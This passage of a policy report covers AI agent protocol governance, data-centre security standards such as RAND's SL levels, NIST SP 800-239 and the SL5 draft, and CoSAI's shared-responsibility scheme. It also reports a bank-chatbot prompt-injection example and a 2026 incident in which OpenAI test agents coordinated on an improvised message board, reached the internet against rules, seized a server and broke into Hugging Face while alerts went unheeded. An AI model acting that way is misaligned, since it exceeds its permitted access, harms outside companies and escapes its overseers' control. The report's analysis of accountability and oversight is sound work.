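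The US government has played a smaller part so far. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed, has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to make agents secure and able to work together. CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, so it can compare competing companies' models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with reduced or no safeguards. Such tests could show how often agents obey instructions hidden in a tool's output, and so which actions most need a person's approval.

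### From one lab to a foundation

Anthropic controlled MCP for its first year, which gave competitors a reason to worry about building on it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. According to TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)*, the payments company Block contributed the agent framework goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving project instructions to programming agents. Google had moved faster with A2A, giving it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, about two months after announcing it.

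Eight companies hold the foundation's top membership level, Platinum: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists the price as $350,000, which would bring in $2.8 million from the eight. Each gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board, full voting rights on key decisions, and influence over the budget and the approval of new projects. The foundation limits this level to eight members and marks it as unavailable, so another company can't buy a place unless one leaves.

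None of the eight is a neocloud or a security start-up. A company with fewer than 100 employees can join as a Silver member for $5,000 to $10,000, depending on whether it already belongs to the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) put total membership at 190 organisations in May 2026, but Associate members have no vote and no representation on the board. In *A Stronger Voice*, an article the foundation published in June, Pineda (2026) admits that the route from wanting to contribute to contributing had "stayed foggy" for members.

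The Platinum companies also make up the Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee, with one representative each. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to add them.

A separate group, the core maintainers, writes MCP's rules. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) lists maintainers from AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's *Governing Board* page also lists one of them, OpenAI's Nick Cooper, along with a chair from AWS and a treasurer from Google. So no single lab controls MCP now, but companies that sell models and cloud services hold many of the important positions.

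Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Earlier in 2026, the core maintainers had to review every proposal in full, which the MCP roadmap at the time called a bottleneck. Working groups now sort proposals in their own areas, and proposals that match the maintainers' priorities, which include agent identity, get faster review. A start-up that proposes a fix outside these priorities will probably wait longer and may need to persuade a working group to support it.

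This arrangement is practical because the maintainers' employers run many of the applications and servers that have to adopt each change. But those companies may be less interested in rules that would make their own products easier to replace. For instance, a standard format for a gateway's permissions and records would help a bank move from Microsoft's gateway to AWS's. An earlier 2026 roadmap did list audit records, gateway behaviour and moving settings between products as problems for businesses, but by November only some of this work had become a named priority.

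### What the early release gave and what it cost

MCP spread quickly. SD Times reported in December 2025 that developers had created more than 10,000 MCP servers in about a year, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted the protocol. By July 2026, downloads of its main programming kits had reached almost 500 million a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a fourfold rise that year. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so the number of downloads isn't the number of users, but such growth would be hard to explain without heavy use. The software company Honeycomb says agents now run nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month.

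Supporters of the early release can argue that this common standard improves security. Without MCP, each lab would probably have built its own connections, and researchers would have had to find the same faults in each one. When the maintainers added the issuer check, they could put it into shared programming kits that thousands of developers use. A committee of competitors might have taken years to agree on a first version, while companies connected agents to their data anyway.

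Critics can point out that access control arrived four months after the protocol and is still optional. Anthropic could have included more of the missing checks from the start, since they were not new ideas. Every server built in the meantime may need repair, and its developer may no longer maintain it. The pasted keys acknowledged in the roadmap suggest that many developers chose the quickest method the protocol allowed.

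Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different kinds of server. An elaborate sign-in process would have added little protection on a user's own computer, where many early servers ran. A server on the internet needs one unless, like a public weather forecast server, it has no need to know who is calling. The project already had an authorisation method in March 2025 and could have required internet servers to use it, but it left authorisation optional then and in every revision since. The case for a strict default is strong for servers that hold private data or can change something.

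Neither adoption figures nor lists of possible attacks can show how common insecure servers are. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) put the official index at close to 2,000 entries in November 2025, about a fifth of the 10,000 servers reported a month later. Researchers who test only the servers in the index could miss those that hobbyists or company departments set up and forgot.

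A useful survey would draw a random sample of servers from both the index and internet scans, and separate those that hold private data from those that don't. With each operator's permission, the testers would send a request with no token and then one with a token issued for a different server. A correctly protected server must refuse both. The testers would also record whether the server still accepts keys that never expire, and how long its operator takes to install a new revision. If most servers with private data passed within a few months of each revision, the early release would look like a good decision. If servers built in 2025 still failed in late 2027, that would be a good reason to make authorisation compulsory in MCP for servers with private data.

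## Who sets security standards for AI data centres, and whether they bind

A data centre that ignores a security standard keeps running, whereas a program that ignores MCP's rules may stop working with other companies' software. A customer, an insurer or a government therefore has to make the data centre's host comply. For years, no standard had been written for AI data centres. Several organisations are now writing one, and some start from a scale that ranks security by the attackers it can stop.

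### Five levels of attacker

The scale comes from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND (2024) studied how attackers might steal a model's weights and sorted the attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each security level should stop one class and all the weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
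| SL3 | Organised criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by capable states |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 attack to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built over decades.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in. Experts then scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attack scored above 1. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company needs specific defences against them only at SL4 or SL5.

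The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about what states can do. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four more had previously. Cloud and data-centre operators were not a separate group. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study, so a security start-up helped create a scale that labs now use.

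RAND's security levels cover only theft of the weights. A host could reach SL4 and still be vulnerable to an intruder who corrupts a training run or shuts it down. RAND also wrote its measures for labs, so a lab and its host have to agree on who carries out each one.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research ideas and lists 44 attack routes. An employee can pass on some of these ideas in a short conversation.

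### Where existing standards fall short

Hosts can already choose from many general security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares the most common ones with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. These include ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. The foundation found that the standards work well in ordinary data centres but leave six gaps in AI training.

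The first gap is traffic inside the cluster. Ordinary standards concentrate on data entering and leaving the building, but most data in a training cluster moves between GPUs, on networks with no obvious place to inspect it. The second gap is the management network, which reaches every server's management controller, so a break-in there can spread across the whole cluster. The third is hardware, because so few companies make AI chips, network cards and switches that a buyer has little power to demand better firmware.

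Existing standards also give too little attention to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. A thief who takes a checkpoint has a working copy of the unfinished model. The fifth gap is detecting and containing attacks. Monitoring tools built for office networks may not keep up with a cluster's traffic, and disconnecting a cluster to investigate an alarm is expensive. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity, so stopping all of it for a day would waste about $100 million.

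The last gap is emanations, the radio and other signals that leak from electronic equipment. A state's spies may be able to recover secrets from these signals, but few standards outside classified work require enough shielding.

The foundation studied only sites with one owner and one tenant. A neocloud whose customers share a network has the same problems and also has to isolate those customers from one another.

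#### Filling in the blanks

The foundation recommends an overlay, which adapts an existing catalogue of controls to a particular use. For example, one control in SP 800-53 requires two people to approve certain actions, but each organisation decides which. In their overlay for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues say this control should focus on operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys, and that at least one of the two people must have passed the strictest staff checks.

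An overlay shows companies that already use SP 800-53 what they need to change. But it may leave some details for each company to decide, so two hosts that both follow it could still protect the same model differently.

### The new standards

#### NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, extends NIST's earlier guidance for scientific supercomputers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, links the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

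The draft covers computing, storage, management systems and the gateways through which outside requests arrive. It leaves the building, power, cooling, staff and most of the supply chain to a separate project. Its recommendations include:

- A person should give final approval before a new model goes into use.
- Hosts should adopt zero trust, which frontier labs already demand of them.
- Some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways in either direction.

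Guo and Tomlinson also argue that snapshot audits work poorly for AI because models and data change often. They want an automatic record of each time somebody handles the data.

These recommendations don't define what counts as compliance. For instance, the draft doesn't specify how low the limit on outgoing data should be, so an auditor couldn't fail a host for setting it too high. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026, and the draft is meant as groundwork for later guidelines.

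CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, is working on a broader framework for the whole data centre. Tomlinson of CAISI presented it at a workshop on 22 July, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026). The draft published five days later still called the framework an ongoing effort.

#### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues' draft is much stricter. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, and published version 0.1 a year later. The task force wants frontier labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

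Under the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building and run only tested and signed programs. The enclaves sit inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world and gives researchers more freedom to experiment. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is the last line of defence.

Other requirements affect the building and the people in it:

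- The secure areas follow US government construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have radio shielding, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them.
- Security staff must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away.
- Only people who have passed the strictest vetting may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

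This network has no outside connection, so a model on it couldn't answer requests from a customer such as a bank. The draft is mainly for a lab whose AI is close to doing the lab's research by itself. At that point, the lab's most valuable models might never leave the building. The lab would need another standard for the models it sells.

SL5 would also make it harder to train one model at several sites. Guo and Tomlinson note that linking data centres gets around the power limits of a single site. Under SL5, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the bandwidth limit has to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one such exchange a day, but concede that training across sites may be infeasible.

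They are also unsure whether a private company can vet staff without government help well enough to keep out a state's agents. That is a serious weakness, because people who pass the vetting may enter the secure rooms unescorted.

Security rules for data centres protect model weights only if no copies are kept elsewhere. In the talk *Security*, the task force's senior director said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own computers, though she expected labs to move them into data centres.

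The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that even the best current practice falls short of SL5. It forecasts that, unless labs change course, AI will automate AI research before they reach that level. MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors, says the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs. These trials could show which rules slow researchers so much that a lab would refuse to adopt them.

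#### SL3, ETSI and the Cloud Security Alliance

Most hosts have more immediate use for SL3, which covers organised criminals and insiders. RAND is working on a standard for this level, which its researcher Jair Aguirre presented at the NIST workshop. Most people who work with a model don't need to read its full weights, so SL3 as described in RAND's 2024 study includes interfaces that let them use the model but not copy it.

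The European standards body ETSI has finished a technical specification, TS 104 033, *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (May 2026). ETSI describes it as a baseline for the machines that train and run models. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it bans remote access to root accounts. It also calls for isolation between users of a shared GPU and for security logs that nobody can alter or delete.

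An assessor could fairly easily check the ban on remote root access. The neocloud where SemiAnalysis found a single root key for all its servers would probably fail. It is less clear how the ban applies to bare-metal servers, because customers run them remotely and need root access. A host and its assessor would have to agree on whether the ban covers the customer's accounts as well as the host's.

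The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls with separate guidance for model providers and cloud companies. This separate guidance could help a lab and a neocloud agree on which controls each is responsible for. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends extending the matrix and NIST's AI overlays to cover the specific needs of AI infrastructure.

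### Who takes part

Thiergart and colleagues thank 19 people by name, in a list they describe as unfinished. Four of them work at Anthropic, and another is OpenAI's security chief. Three others are former security leaders at Google or Google DeepMind. The list also includes two people from the start-up Irregular and the chief executive of Tinfoil, a private-inference start-up.

Fluidstack, Anthropic's data-centre partner, is the only neocloud on the list. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are absent. The task force says its technical group has about 100 members, including data-centre companies, so other hosts may have taken part without being named. Among the named contributors, far more might use or sell SL5 protection than would have to rebuild their data centres to provide it.

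Lab engineers are useful contributors because they know which rules would halt research. But the draft also leaves labs a lot of control. Each lab decides which of its models need SL5, and its own security chief or site manager can certify that the building meets the rules, so a lab in a hurry could approve its own building with no outsider to object. For rooms that hold secret intelligence, a government official decides whether the room meets the rules.

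#### At NIST

Companies gave ten of the 19 talks in the NIST workshop's technical sessions. SMET.ai gave three, the server maker HPE gave two, and AWS, Cisco, Qualcomm, CrowdStrike and Tech Mahindra gave one each. No frontier lab or neocloud gave a talk, though they may have attended or sent written comments on the draft.

AWS has also been involved in this work for longer than most. Its speaker, Lowell Wofford, co-wrote the 2024 supercomputer guidance that the new draft extends and co-chaired the workshop's discussion of computing infrastructure. A neocloud with a small security team would struggle to spare someone for years of such work.

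NIST takes precautions against one kind of self-interest, where a company argues for a security feature and then reveals that it holds the patent on it. In the draft, NIST asks for details of any patents that a host would need to use to comply. It also asks patent holders to promise licences that are either free or on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms.

#### For the building itself

The Security Industry Association, a trade body, is preparing guidance on guards, doors and other physical protection. Jim Black, a security architect at Microsoft, chairs the association's data-centre board, according to Security Systems News' *Data centers under siege*. The first of the association's *Data Center Security Principles* is that security staff should be involved before a company buys land or signs a lease. This is sensible advice for any host, but a company that builds its own sites can follow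 it much more fully than a neocloud that rents space in a finished building.

### Whether strict rules favour large companies

Some security costs are the same for a small site as for a large one. If an SL5 site needs people inside around the clock, the two-person rule requires 336 hours of work a week (2 × 24 × 7). That is 8.4 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. This works out to one job for about every 120 GPUs at a site with 1,000 GPUs, and one for about every 12,000 at a site with 100,000.

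Large cloud providers may also have a head start, because the full SL5 overlay will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's rules for clouds that hold secret data. A company that already hosts such data would have many of the controls in place, while most neoclouds would have to start from scratch.

SL5 would therefore favour large companies, but few hosts will ever need it. A neocloud that rents GPUs to start-ups has no frontier weights to protect. It would suffer only if banks or insurers began to require SL5 as a general mark of quality. That would make little sense, because SL5 networks can't serve outside customers.

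Basic standards cost much less to meet. Turning off remote root access, for example, requires some reorganisation but no new construction. A small, careful host could also benefit from a respected standard that customers recognised.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

According to the draft, SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies, but a voluntary standard can still become compulsory for a host in several ways.

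A government agency can refuse to buy from hosts that don't meet a security standard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says governments could also make the standard a condition of exports. A foreign data centre might then have to meet it before buying American chips.

A bank can write a standard into its contract with a lab, and the lab can put the same terms in its contract with a specialised GPU cloud. The SL5 draft requires companies to pass its supply-chain rules on to their suppliers' subcontractors. NVIDIA already requires outside audits in its agreements with partner clouds.

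Insurers could charge more to hosts that don't meet the standard, or refuse to cover them. Insurers need records of past losses to set fair prices. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that companies have no common terms for events such as the theft of model weights or the poisoning of a training run, which makes these records hard to compare.

An audit gives the customer or insurer a way to check a host's claims, but it doesn't compel the host to do anything. A host that has promised in a contract to pass the audit can face penalties if it fails.

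Parliaments and regulators can require a standard by name. A court might also treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful host would have done.

Contracts and insurance mostly protect the companies that sign them, but IAPS points out that a breach can also harm national security. A neocloud and its customers might reasonably settle for SL3 even though the public would be safer with SL4, and only a government has much reason to require SL4.

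The wording also has to be precise enough to enforce. If a bank's contract required the neocloud to "follow SP 800-239", the two could disagree over how much logging is enough. A ban on remote root access would leave much less room for dispute.

### What the law requires of hosts now

The United States has no general security law for private AI data centres. A host that sells to federal agencies normally needs approval under FedRAMP, the government's scheme for assessing cloud services. Other duties depend on the type of data. Guo and Tomlinson list a US law on patients' records, California's privacy law and rules for sensitive government information. These rules protect the people and agencies that the data concerns, so a host could comply with all of them and still protect a lab's model weights poorly.

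IAPS found that most AI companies had no obligation to report security incidents. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. IAPS urged the US government to include AI data centres in a planned reporting rule for critical infrastructure.

EU law deals with hosts more directly. The NIS2 directive, which member states apply through their own laws, covers cloud and data-centre companies, mainly those of medium size and above. These companies must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires appropriate security for personal data.

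The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to give each model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks. A lab that rents its machines from a neocloud can do this only with the neocloud's help, so it is likely to pass the duty on through their contract.

None of these EU laws requires a host to reach a particular RAND level or follow TS 104 033. A regulator could find a host's security inadequate, but the laws don't specify exactly what a host must do to protect a model's weights.

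### Four ways to enforce a standard

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines seven US schemes that enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Officials and industry groups created the schemes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. Mitch and colleagues propose three similar schemes for AI developers, and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

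Their ratings for security appear in the second column below. The other columns consider how each option might work for hosts.

| Option | Expected security | Speed | Independence | Cost to small hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced rules | High | Slow, needs a new law | Strong | High, unless the rules exempt them |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Faster, uses an existing scheme | Fairly strong | Only for those that want federal business |
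| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Depends on members agreeing | Mixed | Moderate |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Can start at once | Weak | Low |

#### Government-enforced rules

Under the strictest option, Congress would create a new institute to set rules for high-risk developers. Its staff would inspect sites and try to break into systems, much as SemiAnalysis's testers did at neoclouds.

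The institute could also fine companies or suspend their operations. Suspending a host would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, closing the neocloud would stop the bank's loan service. For most faults, a deadline for repairs followed by rising fines would do less damage.

#### Approval for federal use

The second option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. The White House budget office could start this through purchasing policy, without waiting for Congress. Outside assessors would check each company. The requirements would come in three tiers, so a service that handled harmless data would face lighter rules.

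The weakness of setting security standards through government purchasing is that a company can avoid them by not selling to the government. Careless neoclouds that serve only start-ups would probably do this. But if a lab wanted federal approval, the government could require all the lab's hosts to meet the standard too, including those that never deal with an agency.

#### Certification by an industry body

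In the third option, companies would agree on rules, pay outside auditors to check them and list certified members in a public register. Mitch and colleagues expect this to produce weaker standards, because strict ones would deter companies from joining. But members may take rules they wrote themselves more seriously.

They also rate the burden on industry as low, since developers would shape the requirements. The burden might be higher for small hosts. If the largest companies held most of the votes, as they do on the board that oversees MCP's foundation, a neocloud could have to pay for audits against rules that suited AWS.

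#### Self-regulation

The fourth option is closest to how frontier labs work now. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluator METR, examines the policies of 12 companies and finds that measures to protect model weights are a common element. The 12 include Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA but no specialised GPU cloud, so many of the companies that run AI hardware have made no such public commitment.

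The government could still help. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to official penetration tests and staff vetting. Vetting would help with one of the main problems in the SL5 draft, because the government can check records that a private employer can't see.

#### Combining them

Governments can apply different options to different hosts. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching the rules to each company's risk and resources. The federal government could first use its purchasing to set a basic level of security, perhaps close to SL3, because this needs no new law and small hosts could opt out. Congress could require inspections only for hosts, large or small, that hold the weights of a model dangerous enough to need SL4 or SL5. Labs shouldn't decide alone which models are that dangerous.

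## Who answers when a failure crosses company boundaries

A host, a lab and a bank can each follow every rule that applies to them and still lose a customer's data. Somebody then has to stop the leak, tell the people affected and pay for the damage. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the industry group that also works on agents' identity, wants companies to agree on who is responsible for each part of a system before anything goes wrong. In May, its board approved a scheme for this, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026).

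### One owner for each part

In an ordinary cloud service, the provider and the customer divide the security duties between them. CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers, which may belong to five different companies.

| Layer | What it covers | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Business use | Rules for using AI, including the laws of the customer's industry | The organisation that uses the system |
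| Information | The data the system may read, and employees' use of outside AI tools | That organisation and the model provider |
| Application | The product built on the model, with its tools and data connections | The application developer and the agentic provider |
| Platform | The machines and services that run the model | The cloud provider and the model provider |
| Model provider | Training data, the model's safety and its known weaknesses | The model provider |

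An agentic provider supplies the software that runs agents and connects them to tools. Microsoft had divided AI systems into three layers, and CoSAI added a layer for industry rules and another for the supply of models. CoSAI notes that AWS had not published an AI version of its own division of duties by May.

Three of the layers have two owners, but CoSAI's main rule is that each smaller component should have exactly one accountable party. Other companies can do or help with the work. For example, the cloud provider does much of the work on user accounts, but the customer's organisation is accountable for the result.

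CoSAI (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, among others, and its reviewers include people from Google, Amazon and Dell. Nobody listed gives OpenAI or a neocloud as their employer, though some contributors give no employer. Neoclouds therefore had little visible part in deciding what the owner of the platform layer should do.

### A chatbot that gives away customer records

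CoSAI illustrates the scheme with a prompt injection. Suppose the bank has a chatbot that answers customers' questions and can look things up in the bank's database. An attacker types an instruction that gets past the chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot displays other customers' personal details. CoSAI would divide the duties as follows:

| Company | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| The lab | The model's tendency to obey such instructions, and a published description of its known weaknesses |
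| The cloud or neocloud | Isolation that stops the attack from spreading to other tenants |
| The application developer | Checks on what users type, and limits on which records the chatbot can fetch |
| The bank | Classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may see, and having a plan for incidents |

To avoid an argument in which every company blames another, the investigators could start with the chatbot's database permissions. If the chatbot could read every customer's record when it needed only the logged-in customer's, the developer has to fix that. If the bank had approved access to the whole database, the bank has to change that decision.

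The lab's share of the responsibility is harder to judge, because no lab can promise that its model will never obey a hidden instruction, and CoSAI sets no limit on how often a model may fail. A lab that published the weakness could say it had done its duty, while the bank could reply that the model failed far more often than a competitor's.

Responsibility is also less clear if the attacker hides the instruction in a document that the chatbot retrieves, which is a common kind of prompt injection. In a separate table for the kinds of text that reach a model, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for retrieved documents when it rents bare infrastructure, and the application developer responsible for them in a finished product. On a managed platform, which many companies use, CoSAI marks them "Shared", which breaks its own rule of one owner.

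The people whose records leaked don't have to work any of this out. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it lost in 2024 and had to pay $812.02. The bank's customers could claim against the bank and leave it to recover the money from its suppliers, though a small claim over a fare is a weak guide to how a court would treat a large data breach.

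### How duties move as agents gain autonomy

CoSAI adapts a scale from self-driving cars to sort agents into six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5.

| Level | What the agent does | Who is accountable for its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Gives information, or takes single steps that a person starts | The user or the user's organisation |
| L2–L3 | Carries out a plan that a person has approved, or works within limits while a person watches | The application developer |
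| L4–L5 | Works alone in one field, or makes decisions across several | The application developer and the agentic provider together |

The reasoning is that a person can prevent a mistake if they start each step, but not if they only read the records the next morning. An agent that checks loan applications overnight would be at L4, so if it sent an applicant's file to the wrong service, the developer and the agentic provider would share accountability.

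Sharing responsibility brings back the problem that CoSAI set out to solve, and for the agents that can do the most damage. The two companies could split the work more finely, for example by making the provider responsible for whether the off switch works and the developer for which tools the agent can use. But neither would be solely responsible for a bad decision the agent made with tools it was allowed to use.

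For L5 agents, CoSAI advises customers to demand contract clauses that specify who is accountable. It also wants companies to test the off switch of any L4 or L5 agent every month or after each new deployment. Its example emergency plan requires a halt within ten seconds of a safety violation, on the authority of a named incident commander. A company therefore has to choose that person in advance and give them the power to stop valuable work.

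### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
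| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of a package server, and take it offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software |
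| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own systems |
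| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the breach |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face, the victim, did its part in responding to the attack, though commercial models refused to help analyse it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

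OpenAI (2026) at first emphasised that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The later report makes this look less impressive, because the alert that led OpenAI to its agents came three days after Hugging Face had told the public, and OpenAI's message of 17 July was about the safety of its own data.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection and told the public the next day, but the harmful delays had come earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. Its detection and response leaders did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its importance, when they dealt with the damaged server in early July.

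#### Who owned each failure

| What failed | Who controlled it | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| The models' behaviour | OpenAI | OpenAI locked away the research model and is changing how it trains later ones |
| The isolation of the test environment | OpenAI | OpenAI cut the agents' network access and removed the package server |
| The package server's software | JFrog wrote it; OpenAI ran this copy | JFrog, with OpenAI's help in checking the patches |
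| The response to early alerts | OpenAI | OpenAI is rewriting its procedures |
| The processing of uploaded datasets | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Access tokens exposed on the internet | The users they belonged to | Hugging Face replaced affected tokens and advised users to replace theirs |

Under CoSAI's scheme, responsibility is clear for the top of this table. OpenAI was responsible for nearly every layer on its side because it built the model, wrote the instructions, ran the machines and decided how much risk to accept. JFrog is responsible for the flaws in its code, but OpenAI had chosen to give many agents the same credentials for one shared server.

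The failure, however, lay between OpenAI's own teams, so putting OpenAI's name beside every layer would not have stopped the breach. The company needed a named person who knew about all the warnings and could stop the tests. CoSAI also intends its scheme for use inside companies, so OpenAI could have filled in the chart with teams instead of firms.

OpenAI says it is now doing something similar by deciding who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert would have helped only if the staff on call had then stopped the test, which they did not do on 27 June.

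The scheme also fits the case of Modal, a cloud company caught up in the attack, well. OpenAI's agents took over an application that one of Modal's customers had left open to anyone, and used it to reach Hugging Face. Modal says its platform and the isolation between its customers held. By that account, the customer was responsible for the failure because it had left the application open.

The scheme fits Hugging Face less well, because CoSAI designed the layers for companies that build a system together, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A list of failed controls can make a victim look like a partner that did poor work. Hugging Face controlled its dataset processing and had to repair the flaws that let the agents in, but those flaws don't make it answerable for the attack.

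#### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from the model evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

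Their findings are good evidence about the agents, but outsiders can learn little from them about the company. OpenAI set the period the researchers could study, and their review did not cover the company's own investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the researchers say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The researchers admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their wording.

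Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI's account of the missed alerts. CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but OpenAI had hired it. The account is still fairly credible on this point, because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a decision to let the test continue.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked AI companies to keep systematic records of misbehaving agents and to have the most serious cases investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. An investigator who could also examine the company's response would be better able to say who should have stopped the agents.

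### When another company runs the test

Labs also give their models to outside evaluators, which adds another company to the dispute if a test goes wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as separate from incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, the start-up that tests models for labs.

Suppose a lab gives an evaluator a model with reduced safeguards. The evaluator sets up a practice network on rented machines and tells the model to attack it. The list of targets mistakenly includes an address that belongs to a real company, and the model breaks in.

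CoSAI describes eight roles in an AI system, and none of them is an evaluator. The closest is the application developer, because the evaluator chose the targets and gave the model its tools. The evaluator would clearly be responsible for the wrong address. The lab is the model provider and would be responsible for how the model behaves, including whether it stops when it detects signs that a target is real.

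It is less clear who should have been watching. The evaluator can see the network traffic, and the lab may be able to see the model's reasoning if the model runs on the lab's own servers, so each could assume that the other would raise the alarm. The company that owns the machines can probably see only that a tenant is sending a lot of traffic. CoSAI doesn't settle the question, because at this level of autonomy it makes the application developer share accountability with the agentic provider, which would include the lab only if it also supplied the software that runs the agent.

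A short agreement before the test would settle most of this. It would name who approves the list of targets, who watches the agents, who can stop them at any hour, and who must call the victim. Without a named caller, a lab and an evaluator that both want to protect their reputations may spend days discussing who should make the call.

### The ten practices of October 2026

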